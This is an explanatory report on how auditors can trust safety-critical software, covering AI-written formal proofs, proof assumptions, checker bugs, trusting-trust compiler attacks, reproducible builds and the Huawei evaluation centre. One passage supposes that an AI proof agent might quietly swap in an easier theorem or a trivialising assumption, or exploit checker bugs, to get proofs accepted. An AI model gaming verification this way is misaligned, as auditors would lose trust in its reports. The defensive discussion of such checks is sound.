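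The work took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code (Schock, 2026). The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the library, and the system proved the copy insecure in both cases. This is good evidence that the specifications are strong enough to exclude some real mistakes. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the verified binary is a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library.

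The difficulty of proving software correct depends heavily on the processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete run of a program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. The program includes glibc, the usual Linux C library. A simpler C library compiled for RISC-V compares two strings using 14 instructions with 4 jumps. The string comparison function that glibc selected for Leip's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, and the proof had to cover this function, which runs before the program's own first line.

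According to Leip's theorem, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem restricts what it can print before then. The model covers single-threaded programs without dynamic linking, and the proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. The release came only about six weeks after the project started, and Zellic calls it a research preview.

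Microsoft ships a cryptographic library, SymCrypt, that includes code proved to compute correct results. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes work on 16,700 lines of code in the Rust programming language, some deployed and some experimental. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where AI agents prove that it computes what the cryptographic standard prescribes and never aborts with an error. At the start of the project, part of one algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm.

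These proofs cover source code, so they assume that the Rust compiler is correct. They also assume that Aeneas is correct, and Aeneas does not support concurrency. The proofs do not cover side channels, which leak secret data through things like timing. Microsoft looks for those leaks with separate tests on the binaries.

| Software | Size | Lines of proof and specification | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
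| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 | About a week per new algorithm by the end, plus review |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| Signal test program | Part of one library | 6.5 million | 4 weeks |
| 239 fuzz tests | About 18,000 instructions per binary | 180 million | A few weeks |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, ten times as many as seL4's. Proofs about machine instructions have to cover more detail, and brevity matters less when an AI agent writes the proof. A proof of that length would have been too expensive when experts had to write every line.

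### Which limits have fallen

The labour required was the main obstacle to proving software correct, but that obstacle has largely gone for programs of up to about ten thousand lines. Larger programs still need a serious investment. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk bet that would still take a lot of resources.

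Two other limits have weakened. Engineers used to design software for verification, as they did with seL4, but nobody designed xv6 with proof in mind, and the Signal proofs cover the library's code without modification. Removing the compiler from the trusted base used to require a verified compiler like CompCert, but proofs about binaries now remove it too.

Updates are also less of a problem. Changing a line of code can break a proof, but agents can now repair the broken parts, and the checker confirms whether the repair worked. Ho and colleagues say this removes much of the tedium of updating proofs when code changes often.

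Size still limits what can be proved about a whole vehicle. A modern car runs tens of millions of lines of code on dozens of computers. Anthropic's 239 binaries contain perhaps 4 million instructions in total, but each has its own theorem, and no theorem covers how the programs behave together. For a car, engineers would have to state what each controller guarantees to the others, such as the maximum age of a wheel-speed message, and then prove that every controller meets its guarantees. The most ambitious attempt on a single large program is still far from complete. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied functions from the main implementation of Python into Lean one by one. The Lean code is 613,318 lines long and covers 16% of the program. The work led to 418 bug reports, but the theorems are about the copies, which the agents compared with the original only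 by testing.

Vehicle software usually runs many tasks at once. Proofs of concurrent software are now possible but not routine. The xv6 proof handles eight cores, but the Anthropic and Zellic proofs use single-threaded models, and Aeneas doesn't support concurrency.

Timing is a more serious gap. The xv6 theorem is a safety property in the technical sense, meaning it only rules out bad outputs, so a system that does nothing satisfies it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich can run xv6 to show that it responds. That is enough for a teaching system, but brakes have to respond within milliseconds every time, and none of the properties described above includes a deadline. Engineers have other ways to calculate the longest time a piece of code can take, and a brake controller would need that analysis as well as a proof.

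Some of the software in a vehicle has no adequate specification to be proved against. For example, nobody can write down exactly which patterns of camera pixels show a pedestrian. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) makes a similar point about user interfaces, arguing that correctness is harder to define the closer software gets to people.

However, an auditor may not need a proof about the whole vehicle. The xv6 theorem implies that no user program, however badly written, can corrupt the kernel's memory. A car with a kernel verified in this way could run an unverified music player on the same computer as safety software with less risk, provided someone also showed that the player could not use up the processor's time. Proof can also support the claim that the simple backup in a two-channel system like Sizewell B's is probably perfect, because such a backup is often small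 enough to verify completely.

### Auditing a proof that nobody can read

At 100 lines an hour, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal. An auditor can instead run the proof checker on a separate computer and get the same answer as the developer, without trusting the developer or the AI that wrote the proof. This is better than the usual reliance on test records, where the auditor mostly has to believe that the developer ran the tests as described. For extra assurance, the auditor can ask for a check in a second proof assistant. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean.

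A successful check means only that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. An AI agent under pressure to succeed might change the theorem to an easier one or add an assumption that makes it trivial. Lean's comparator tool guards against this by checking the finished proof against the approved theorem. Axiom uses comparator to constrain the AI agent it built to write Lean proofs, and Keles reports that the tool is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof.

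People still have to read the theorem and the definitions behind it. For Signal, these come to about 26,000 lines, which would take one reviewer between six and seven weeks at the same reading speed. That is realistic for an audit, but not easy. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this part was the main human bottleneck, because Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the staff spent most of their time revising them until an auditor could follow each line. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification and the model.

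An auditor can also test a specification by planting faults, as the Signal team did. If the auditor adds a known error to the brake software and the theorem can still be proved, the theorem is too weak to exclude that error. This takes little effort now that agents can redo the proof, and understanding the result requires no special knowledge of logic.

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that someone has proved about it. Proofs used to take so long and draw so much expert scrutiny that readers could assume they established something important. Now that anyone can order a proof, a company could truthfully advertise "formally verified" brakes after proving only that their software never crashes. A useful certificate would state the property, the exact binary, the processor model and the assumptions, so that a carmaker could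 check whether they match the controller it plans to install.

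## What a correctness proof assumes

A proof about software is always conditional, so a certificate for verified software has to list the proof's assumptions. Given a proof, the machine will do what people need if the model describes the real machine faithfully, the proof checker is sound (it never accepts an invalid proof), and the specification captures what people need. The proof shows only that the model meets the specification, so engineers and auditors have to support these three conditions with other evidence.

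Suppose an assessor sees a 5% chance of a serious mistake in the specification, a 1% chance of one in the model, and a 0.1% chance that the checker accepted a bad proof. The chance that at least one of these went wrong is at most the sum, 6.1%. A perfect checker would lower that limit to 6%, while halving the chance of a specification mistake would lower it to 3.6%. These percentages are invented. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) warn in *BP*, a critique of how people read security proofs, that such estimates are hard to justify without a lot of data. But the bugs researchers have found in verified software have also been mostly outside the checker.

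### Wrong, incomplete and missing requirements

A specification can require something harmful. If the brake controller's specification said to release the brakes whenever two wheel-speed sensors disagree, a correct controller would release them as soon as one wheel locked on ice. A specification can also be incomplete. It might cover working sensors and dead sensors but not a sensor that keeps repeating its last reading, and the proof would then hold whatever the controller did in that case. It can also omit a whole subject, such as what the controller should do with malformed messages from a garage's diagnostic computer.

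Brake experts can find a wrong requirement by reading it. Formal methods help find incomplete or vague ones, because a computer can check whether the listed cases cover every combination of inputs, and vague wording is hard to translate into logic. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into diagrams with an exact meaning, and found that this helped identify ambiguities and gaps. If the requirements omit a subject entirely, nothing in the document shows the omission, so people have to find it elsewhere, in accident reports or conversations with mechanics.

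A theorem about a program can seem complete but leave out important requirements. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how an AI system converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original data. A program that simply copied the file at both steps would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem does not guarantee that files get smaller, that other programs can read the compressed files, or that the decompressor can handle a corrupt file. The converted library did pass zlib's tests, which presumably cover some of these properties.

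### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 slows down with ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and with thrust reversers on the engines. Using either in flight could be disastrous, so the designers made the aircraft check that it was on the ground first:

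- The spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and added about 20 knots to their approach speed, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind. They banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left shock absorber compressed only nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers did not start to work until then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The pilots could not override the logic. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

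The braking logic did what its designers had specified, so a proof of the software against that specification would have succeeded and changed nothing. The mistake was in an assumption about the world. Let S be the specified rule, R what the passengers needed (spoilers and reversers that work whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and never in flight), and D the designers' assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon has its weight on both landing gears. Then

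S and D together imply R

Verification can establish that the software satisfies S. At Warsaw, D was false for nine seconds.

The rule was not clearly wrong. A lower threshold would have deployed the spoilers sooner in Warsaw but given less protection against a false signal in the air. The investigators blamed the crew's decisions, since the pilots could have abandoned the landing, and said the design of the braking logic and gaps in the manual had contributed. An auditor who only compared the code with the specification would have found nothing wrong. It would have been more useful to ask which weather and landing techniques could make D false, and for how long.

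### Specification as the bottleneck

The German project Verisoft XT verified core parts of PikeOS, a small operating system kernel used in aircraft. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012) concluded that specification, largely of the software's internals, had replaced proof as the bottleneck. Their tool checked one function at a time, so every function needed a contract stating what its callers must guarantee and what it guarantees in return. The functions shared a lot of data, so changing one contract often meant changing others. The kernel's memory manager needed five lines of annotation for each line of code.

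AI agents can now do much of this internal work, as they did for xv6 and Signal. The outer requirements are harder to delegate. For example, the PikeOS manual described a call that changes a task's priority and returns the old one. But another task could interrupt the call and change the priority, so the returned value might not be the one the caller expected. Engineers can fill such gaps by reading the code, but Baumann and colleagues point out that they may then copy the code's mistakes into the specification.

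They also found that their tool did not distinguish requirements from annotations that only helped complete the proof. An auditor needs to see the difference because developers can rewrite the helper annotations freely, but changing a requirement changes what has been proved.

In 2026, Tolmach and Klaus made a similar point about AI-written specifications, citing several benchmarks. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it largely reproduced the one in the appendix of the original paper on Raft, the algorithm etcd uses. The formal model passed every check but had little to do with etcd itself. Specifications written by leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only around 46% for agreement with the real code.

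Another of their examples starts from the deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. An AI tool translated this into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and anything follows from it, which makes the wrong claim provable. A theorem about brakes that assumes the pedal is both pressed and released would also be true but useless. An auditor can guard against this by asking for one concrete example in which all the premises hold.

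### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 kernel has one of the clearest published lists of assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs depend on the following:

| Part of the system | Assumption | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct | A mistake in the code that enters or leaves the kernel |
| Hardware | It follows its manual, runs within its limits, and nobody has tampered with it | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory |
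| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly | The processor uses an outdated memory address |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in the right starting state | A wrong initial setting |
| Devices | None writes directly to memory, or those that do behave | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| Leaks (confidentiality proof only) | The model includes every route by which information can travel | One program times another |

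The proof itself could also have a gap, because the developers worked out by hand which conditions guarantee that the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. They proved that these conditions hold, but no checker can confirm that they thought of all of them.

The proof in the original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now removes that assumption by verifying the compiled binary. But seL4 does not have every proof on every platform, so an auditor has to look up which proofs cover the exact configuration.

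The assumption about devices is particularly hard to meet. Disks and network cards commonly write straight to memory (direct memory access), and the kernel cannot in general prevent this. Whoever builds the system has to verify the drivers or add hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach. Meier and Liu (2024) argue in *seL4 as a CPU Driver* that seL4's hardware assumptions do not match reality, because a modern chip is a network of components running untrustworthy firmware. If so, the proof is still valid, but another component on the chip may be able to overwrite the kernel.

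Models can also leave out part of the processor. In November 2012, seL4's developers finished a proof that the kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between programs. They warned that if someone moved seL4 to a new processor, the proof might still hold even if the kernel did not clear a register it never read, which one program could use to signal to another. Murray and van Oorschot report that, within a month, a researcher found such a channel on the very processor for which the team had verified the kernel. The channel used a small piece of processor state that tracks certain memory accesses. The kernel never used this state, so the model did not include it and the kernel did not clear it.

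This proof also applies only if the kernel does not deliver device interrupts, the signals hardware sends when it needs servicing, to application programs. Those programs must instead repeatedly check each device for new events. If a brake supplier switched interrupts back on, the kernel would work normally, but the proof would no longer apply.

### Why models leave out time

Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who sees only "yes" or "no" may need 26^8 guesses, about 209 billion. But a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker with a precise clock can find the letters one at a time, in at most 26 guesses each, or 208 in total.

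Someone could still prove that the program reveals nothing except "yes" or "no". The typical model describes how each instruction changes registers and memory, but not how long the instruction takes. Two runs that end in the same state are identical in the model, even if one took twice as long. According to Murray and van Oorschot, almost all large proofs about information flow leave out timing.

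Adding timing to the model is difficult because the duration of an instruction depends on what is in the processor's caches and what else is running. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, note that engineers who need tables of instruction timings often have to rely on private documents or reverse engineering, so the tables probably contain mistakes.

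A hardware model that includes caches can still be wrong. In January 2018, researchers revealed the Spectre attacks, which exploit the way modern processors start on instructions before knowing whether they will need them. The processor discards the results of unneeded instructions, but traces remain in the cache. Before then, a careful engineer could have proved that a program touches only certain parts of the cache, but the conclusion would have been false for nearly every fast processor on sale. Rowhammer attacks undermine a more basic assumption, that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. They flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

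### Bugs in proof checkers

Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. They think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers could hit one by accident and so believe a false theorem about their compiler. This argument is convincing when the developers are honest, but less so for a supplier with something to hide or an AI agent trained to get its proofs accepted.

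People found several bugs in Lean in 2026 that a dishonest author could exploit. Patrick Hulin discovered one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (Lean release notes, 2026). It allowed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel to make the kernel accept any theorem. The bug did not affect Lean's comparator tool. Six days later, the developers fixed another bug that did affect comparator (separate Lean release notes, 2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have this second bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

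In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short bogus proof of the theorem, which Lean 4.33.1 accepted because of a bug. Anthropic's real proof has 13 million lines. Lean's developers have since fixed this bug as well.

Flaws in proof checkers do not make them the weakest part of an audit. Lean has at least four independent kernels, and a fraudulent proof would have to pass every one the auditor runs. The auditor can also recheck an old proof after each fix to the checker, provided the certificate records which versions the developer used. Rocq users can switch off some of the kernel's safeguards and then prove a contradiction in a few lines, but a separate tool lists any safeguards that are off. Monniaux and Boulmé report that CompCert disables none of them.

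### The unverified parts of CompCert

The correctness theorem for CompCert, a verified C compiler, applies only to source programs with a well-defined meaning, and it does not cover every step from source file to running program. Unverified code does some of the work of reading the C source. After the verified passes, unverified code also expands certain shorthand instructions into real ones and prints the result as assembly code, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into a binary.

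Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed these parts and their recorded bugs. CompCert's front end misapplied a rule for deciding which of two variables with the same name to use, and set aside three bytes instead of four. Most of the bugs were in the last stage. For some instructions that calculate a × b + c, CompCert printed the three numbers in the wrong order. A version for another processor printed "and" instead of its opposite, "nand". A mistake in the code that copies blocks of memory produced wrong programs on four processor families without warning.

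Several other errors in CompCert were harmless when made. Some shorthand instructions overwrote a register that the specification listed as untouched. CompCert happened never to keep anything important in that register, but a developer could have added an optimisation that stored a needed value there, proved it correct, and shipped a compiler that produced faulty code. An auditor who approves an update because all the proofs still pass would miss this kind of error.

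None of the bugs was in the verified parts of CompCert, and Monniaux and Boulmé say the total is many orders of magnitude lower than for ordinary compilers. Most of the bugs came from tedious code that nobody had tested systematically. They add that researchers devote a lot of attention to removing theoretical weaknesses that have never caused a known bug in CompCert, and that testing the compiler's description of the processor would do more good.

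Two proofs cannot necessarily be combined, either. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, on why his team did not compile seL4 with CompCert and claim a proof from specification to assembly code. The two projects wrote their own definitions of C in different logics, and nobody could be certain that the definitions agreed. The team preferred to check the output of an ordinary compiler.

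Running a verified program can expose the same kind of gap. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified Lean version of zlib with random inputs. The tests, 105 million runs in all, found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs.

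### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores data on several computers and uses a protocol to keep the copies consistent. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

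| System | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code | Verified protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The connecting code passes data between the verified program and the network or disk. Verdi's connecting code worked correctly only if a single read from the network returned a client's whole request. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed trying to interpret the first piece. Chapar's protocol required a reliable network, but its connecting code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

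IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, although users might well expect that. Two of the bugs in its tools were more worrying for an auditor, because they could make the tools approve incorrect programs.

The column of zeros is strong evidence in favour of proof. Protocols like these are notoriously hard to program, and mature systems without proofs have many known bugs of this sort, but the researchers searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols and found none. The 16 bugs in the other columns are a reason not to skip testing, because many of them had serious consequences, such as crashed servers or wrong answers.

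The study covers only three prototypes and excludes the operating system and hardware, so the proportions may differ in other systems. But it gives an auditor a good idea of where to look. The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code each, and a testing tool built for the study detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend proof far beyond software. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provable safety is the only way to keep very powerful AI under control, and that it should cover both AI systems and the hardware they run on. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof linking them. In one of their examples,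 a machine that makes DNA, the proof would show that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit for any requested sequence.

Andrew Dickson objected that nobody can build or check models good enough for this. He argued that to predict what a new virus would do to people, a model would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The model would also need accurate data about the body's starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that rate would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

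Dickson also draws a comparison with space missions. NASA's engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave assurance about bugs in the code, but not about the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

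Defenders of the proposals reply that useful properties can be much narrower. For example, a DNA synthesizer could be designed not to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Proving that it works requires a model of the machine and a way to compare sequences, but no model of the human body. Other suggestions include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

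Proof works well for the comparison of sequences, an ordinary software property of the kind that AI agents now prove routinely. But the guarantee does not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or a customer who orders harmless fragments and joins them together. Proof works less well for another of the proposals, hardware that is guaranteed to detect tampering and erase its secret keys. That guarantee depends on how sensors respond to every drill, chemical and temperature an attacker might try, and nobody has a complete list of those. Easier proofs have not changed this, because the difficulty is in modelling the attacks and the sensors' responses.

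Dickson accepts the use of formal models for rough estimates of risk, and other engineers already work this way. Murray and van Oorschot observe that people do not call a bridge "proved" safe, although its designers relied on mathematics throughout. A proof could show that the car's controller commands full braking whenever the driver presses the pedal hard. The distance the car then travels depends on its tyres, its brake pads and the road, which engineers have to measure.

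## Whether the audited source code is the code that runs

An auditor's findings about a brake controller's source code, whether from reading it or checking a proof about it, apply to a particular car only if the binary in that car was built from that source. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software, and planted a program on the machine that built its main product. Whenever a build started, the program swapped one source file for a version with a back door and then restored the original, so a review of the stored source code would not have found the back door. Up to 18,000 customers installed the resulting software, which carried the company's genuine digital signature.

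### Thompson's argument about compilers

The back door in SolarWinds's product did at least appear in a source file for a few moments. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a back door that survives with no trace in any source code. His argument has four premises:

1. A program can reproduce itself. Programmers can write one that prints an exact copy of its own source, and it can carry any amount of extra material along.
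2. A compiler's binary can contain information that its source lacks, because programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the old binary to compile the new source.
3. A compiler can recognise a particular program and deliberately mistranslate it.
4. The program it recognises can be the compiler itself.

Thompson illustrates the second premise with a harmless example. C programmers write "\n" for a new line, and he wanted to add "\v" for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The compiler's source has to contain the number 11 the first time he compiles this change. Once the new binary exists, he can replace the number in the source with "\v", because the binary already translates that correctly. Every new binary after that contains the number, even though the source no longer does.

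Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a second, secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes. He then compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted the changes from the source. After that, the clean source produced a corrupted compiler, which produced a corrupted login program, for as long as people used each compiler to build the next. Thompson adds that someone could hide the same trick in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that it gets harder to detect at each lower level.

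A verified compiler is not immune either. CompCert's proof is about its source, which an ordinary compiler has to turn into a binary.

If programmers rewrite the compiler's source so much that the corrupted compiler no longer recognises it, the new version will not be corrupted. But simpler attacks through compilers have happened. Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, infected a library belonging to the Delphi compiler, so every program compiled on an infected computer carried the virus to other developers. In 2015, many Chinese developers downloaded altered copies of Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to their iPhone apps.

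### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler worked out a reply to Thompson, which he set out most fully in his doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Suppose an auditor has the source code of a compiler, s, and a binary, A, that its makers say they produced by compiling s with an earlier copy of A. The auditor chooses an unrelated compiler, T, and does the following:

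1. Compile s with T. Call the result B1.
2. Compile s again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
3. Compare B2 with A, bit by bit.

B1 and A contain different instructions because T translates source code in its own way. But if both are faithful translations of s, they should behave identically and produce the same output when given s as input. A produces another copy of A, and B1 produces B2, so B2 and A should match. If A contains Thompson's back door, it will put the back door into its output but B1 will not, so B2 will not match A.

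T can be slow and can even contain back doors, as long as none of them affects how it translates s. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt T so that it recognised the source of a rival compiler and inserted the same back door. The auditor can make this very unlikely by choosing a T that is older than A, or by repeating the check with several compilers. The check also requires that T compiles s correctly, that the compiler being checked gives the same output every time, and that the computer running the check has not been tampered with. Wheeler checked the widely used GNU C compiler with one from Intel and got an exact match. He also showed that the method detects a deliberate back door in a Lisp compiler.

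A match shows only that the compiler's binary corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read that source code, and a modern compiler has millions of lines. The brake supplier probably bought its compiler from a vendor that keeps the source code secret. If so, the auditor cannot do the check without the vendor's help.

Since 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, have been able to build their compilers in a long chain that starts from a 357-byte program, which a person can check by hand. The chain still needs an existing operating system kernel and some helper programs to run.

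### Why two builds of the same source differ

Wheeler's comparison works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same binary, and most software doesn't compile that way unless the developers take precautions. A build is reproducible if the same source, built in a defined software environment, gives the identical binary on different machines and at different times (*Lila*, 2026). Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare the result with the binary the developer distributes.

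Builds of the same source code mostly differ for mundane reasons. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of builds for trusted execution environments (protected areas of processors), lists timestamps, file paths and archive metadata among the common causes. File order is another common cause.

| Cause | What ends up in the binary | Usual remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamps | The moment of the build | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
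| Paths | The folder where the developer kept the source | Agree on a folder, or remove the path |
| Ordering | Files in whatever order the disk listed them | Sort the list before building |
| Archive metadata | The owner and date of each packed file | Set them to fixed values |

Two parties can compare their binaries by each calculating a cryptographic hash of their own copy, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. If they don't, a tool called diffoscope can unpack both files and show where they differ.

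Some researchers consider bit-for-bit equality too strict. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a study of an app store for free Android software, describes a proposal by Pöll and Roland for "accountable builds", which permit differences that have a legitimate explanation. This is easier for developers, but the auditor must judge every difference, and a small one can matter a great deal. On x86 processors, the short instructions for "jump if less" and "jump if less or equal" differ by one bit. A reviewer could easily dismiss that difference as noise, but it could determine whether a safety limit applies when a reading exactly equals it.

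Large software distributions have met the strict standard for most of their packages. According to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), 95.2% of the packages in Debian's main version for PCs were reproducible in November 2023, as were 75.8% of those in Arch Linux. No large distribution required reproducibility at that point, though some individual projects, such as Tor Browser and Bitcoin Core, test that each new release is reproducible before publishing it. At Debian's rate, about 24 of 500 packages picked at random for a medical device would not be reproducible.

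Debian's percentage comes from building each package twice in test environments. This shows that the package can be reproduced, but not that the copy users download came from the published source. Arch's rebuilderd system checks the distributed packages by letting outsiders rebuild them on their own machines. *Lila* presents a tool that spreads this monitoring over many independent participants, so an attacker could not hide a bad binary by corrupting only one of them.

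Aircraft and trains stay in service for decades, so an auditor may need to reproduce a build long after the original tools have left the market. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism about Nix, a system that records the exact version of every tool and library used in a build. The researchers rebuilt about 710,000 packages from snapshots dating from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% came out identical, and the rate was generally higher for newer snapshots. About 15% of the failures were due to build dates in the output.

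Reproducible builds do not replace Wheeler's check, because if every rebuilder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary and report a match.

### The release that differed from the repository

The auditor also needs to know that the source used for the build is the source that people reviewed. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a remote Linux machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, compression tools included in nearly every Linux distribution.

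Anyone could inspect each change to the source in the project's public repository, but distributions built the software from the project's release packages. These contained a build script that was not in the repository. On certain systems, the script extracted hidden code from files that looked like damaged test archives and added it to the finished library. The code would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines. Whoever planted it had contributed useful work for more than two years under the name Jia Tan and had become one of the project's maintainers.

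A reproducible build would not have exposed this back door, because two people building from the same release package would have got the same binary. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release packages often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference didn't look suspicious. It is safer for auditors to build directly from the reviewed repository. They should also ask what each unreadable file is for, since the repository contained the "damaged" archives.

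### Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment

Britain spent a decade trying to establish the link between source code and binary for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Phone networks carry emergency calls, and the government considered Huawei a higher-risk supplier. Under an agreement between Huawei and the government, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. From 2014 it was supervised by an oversight board, which the head of the NCSC chaired, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. The other members were officials and representatives of the network operators.

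The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. They all needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months. In 2017, three recruits failed the clearance process after starting work and had to leave. The staff examined Huawei's source code on secure premises and tested its equipment on copies of British operators' networks. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators.

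The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury first tried to match Huawei's binaries to the source code in 2011, and failed. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, Huawei's head office had been sending the centre only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide the complete source code. It redelivered the code during 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The centre had therefore spent years reviewing source code that could not have produced the binaries in use.

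The auditors in Banbury had Huawei's full source code, but Huawei could not reliably build the same binary from it twice. The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes a pilot with four products, after which only one could be built repeatably to match the released version. The board concluded that it could offer "only limited assurance", because nobody could trace the source code the auditors examined to the programs running in British networks.

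A year later, there had been little progress. No British operator had been able to install the one matching version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not provide. In the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the board listed the reasons why the builds were not repeatable:

- The virtual machines used for builds were not clean at the start, and many contained source code left over from earlier builds.
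- Some compilers did not give the same output every time, or optimised the code differently depending on settings in the build environment.
- Components with the same version number sometimes had significant differences.

The centre and the NCSC decided that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch instead of continuing to match products one at a time. The board again gave only limited assurance.

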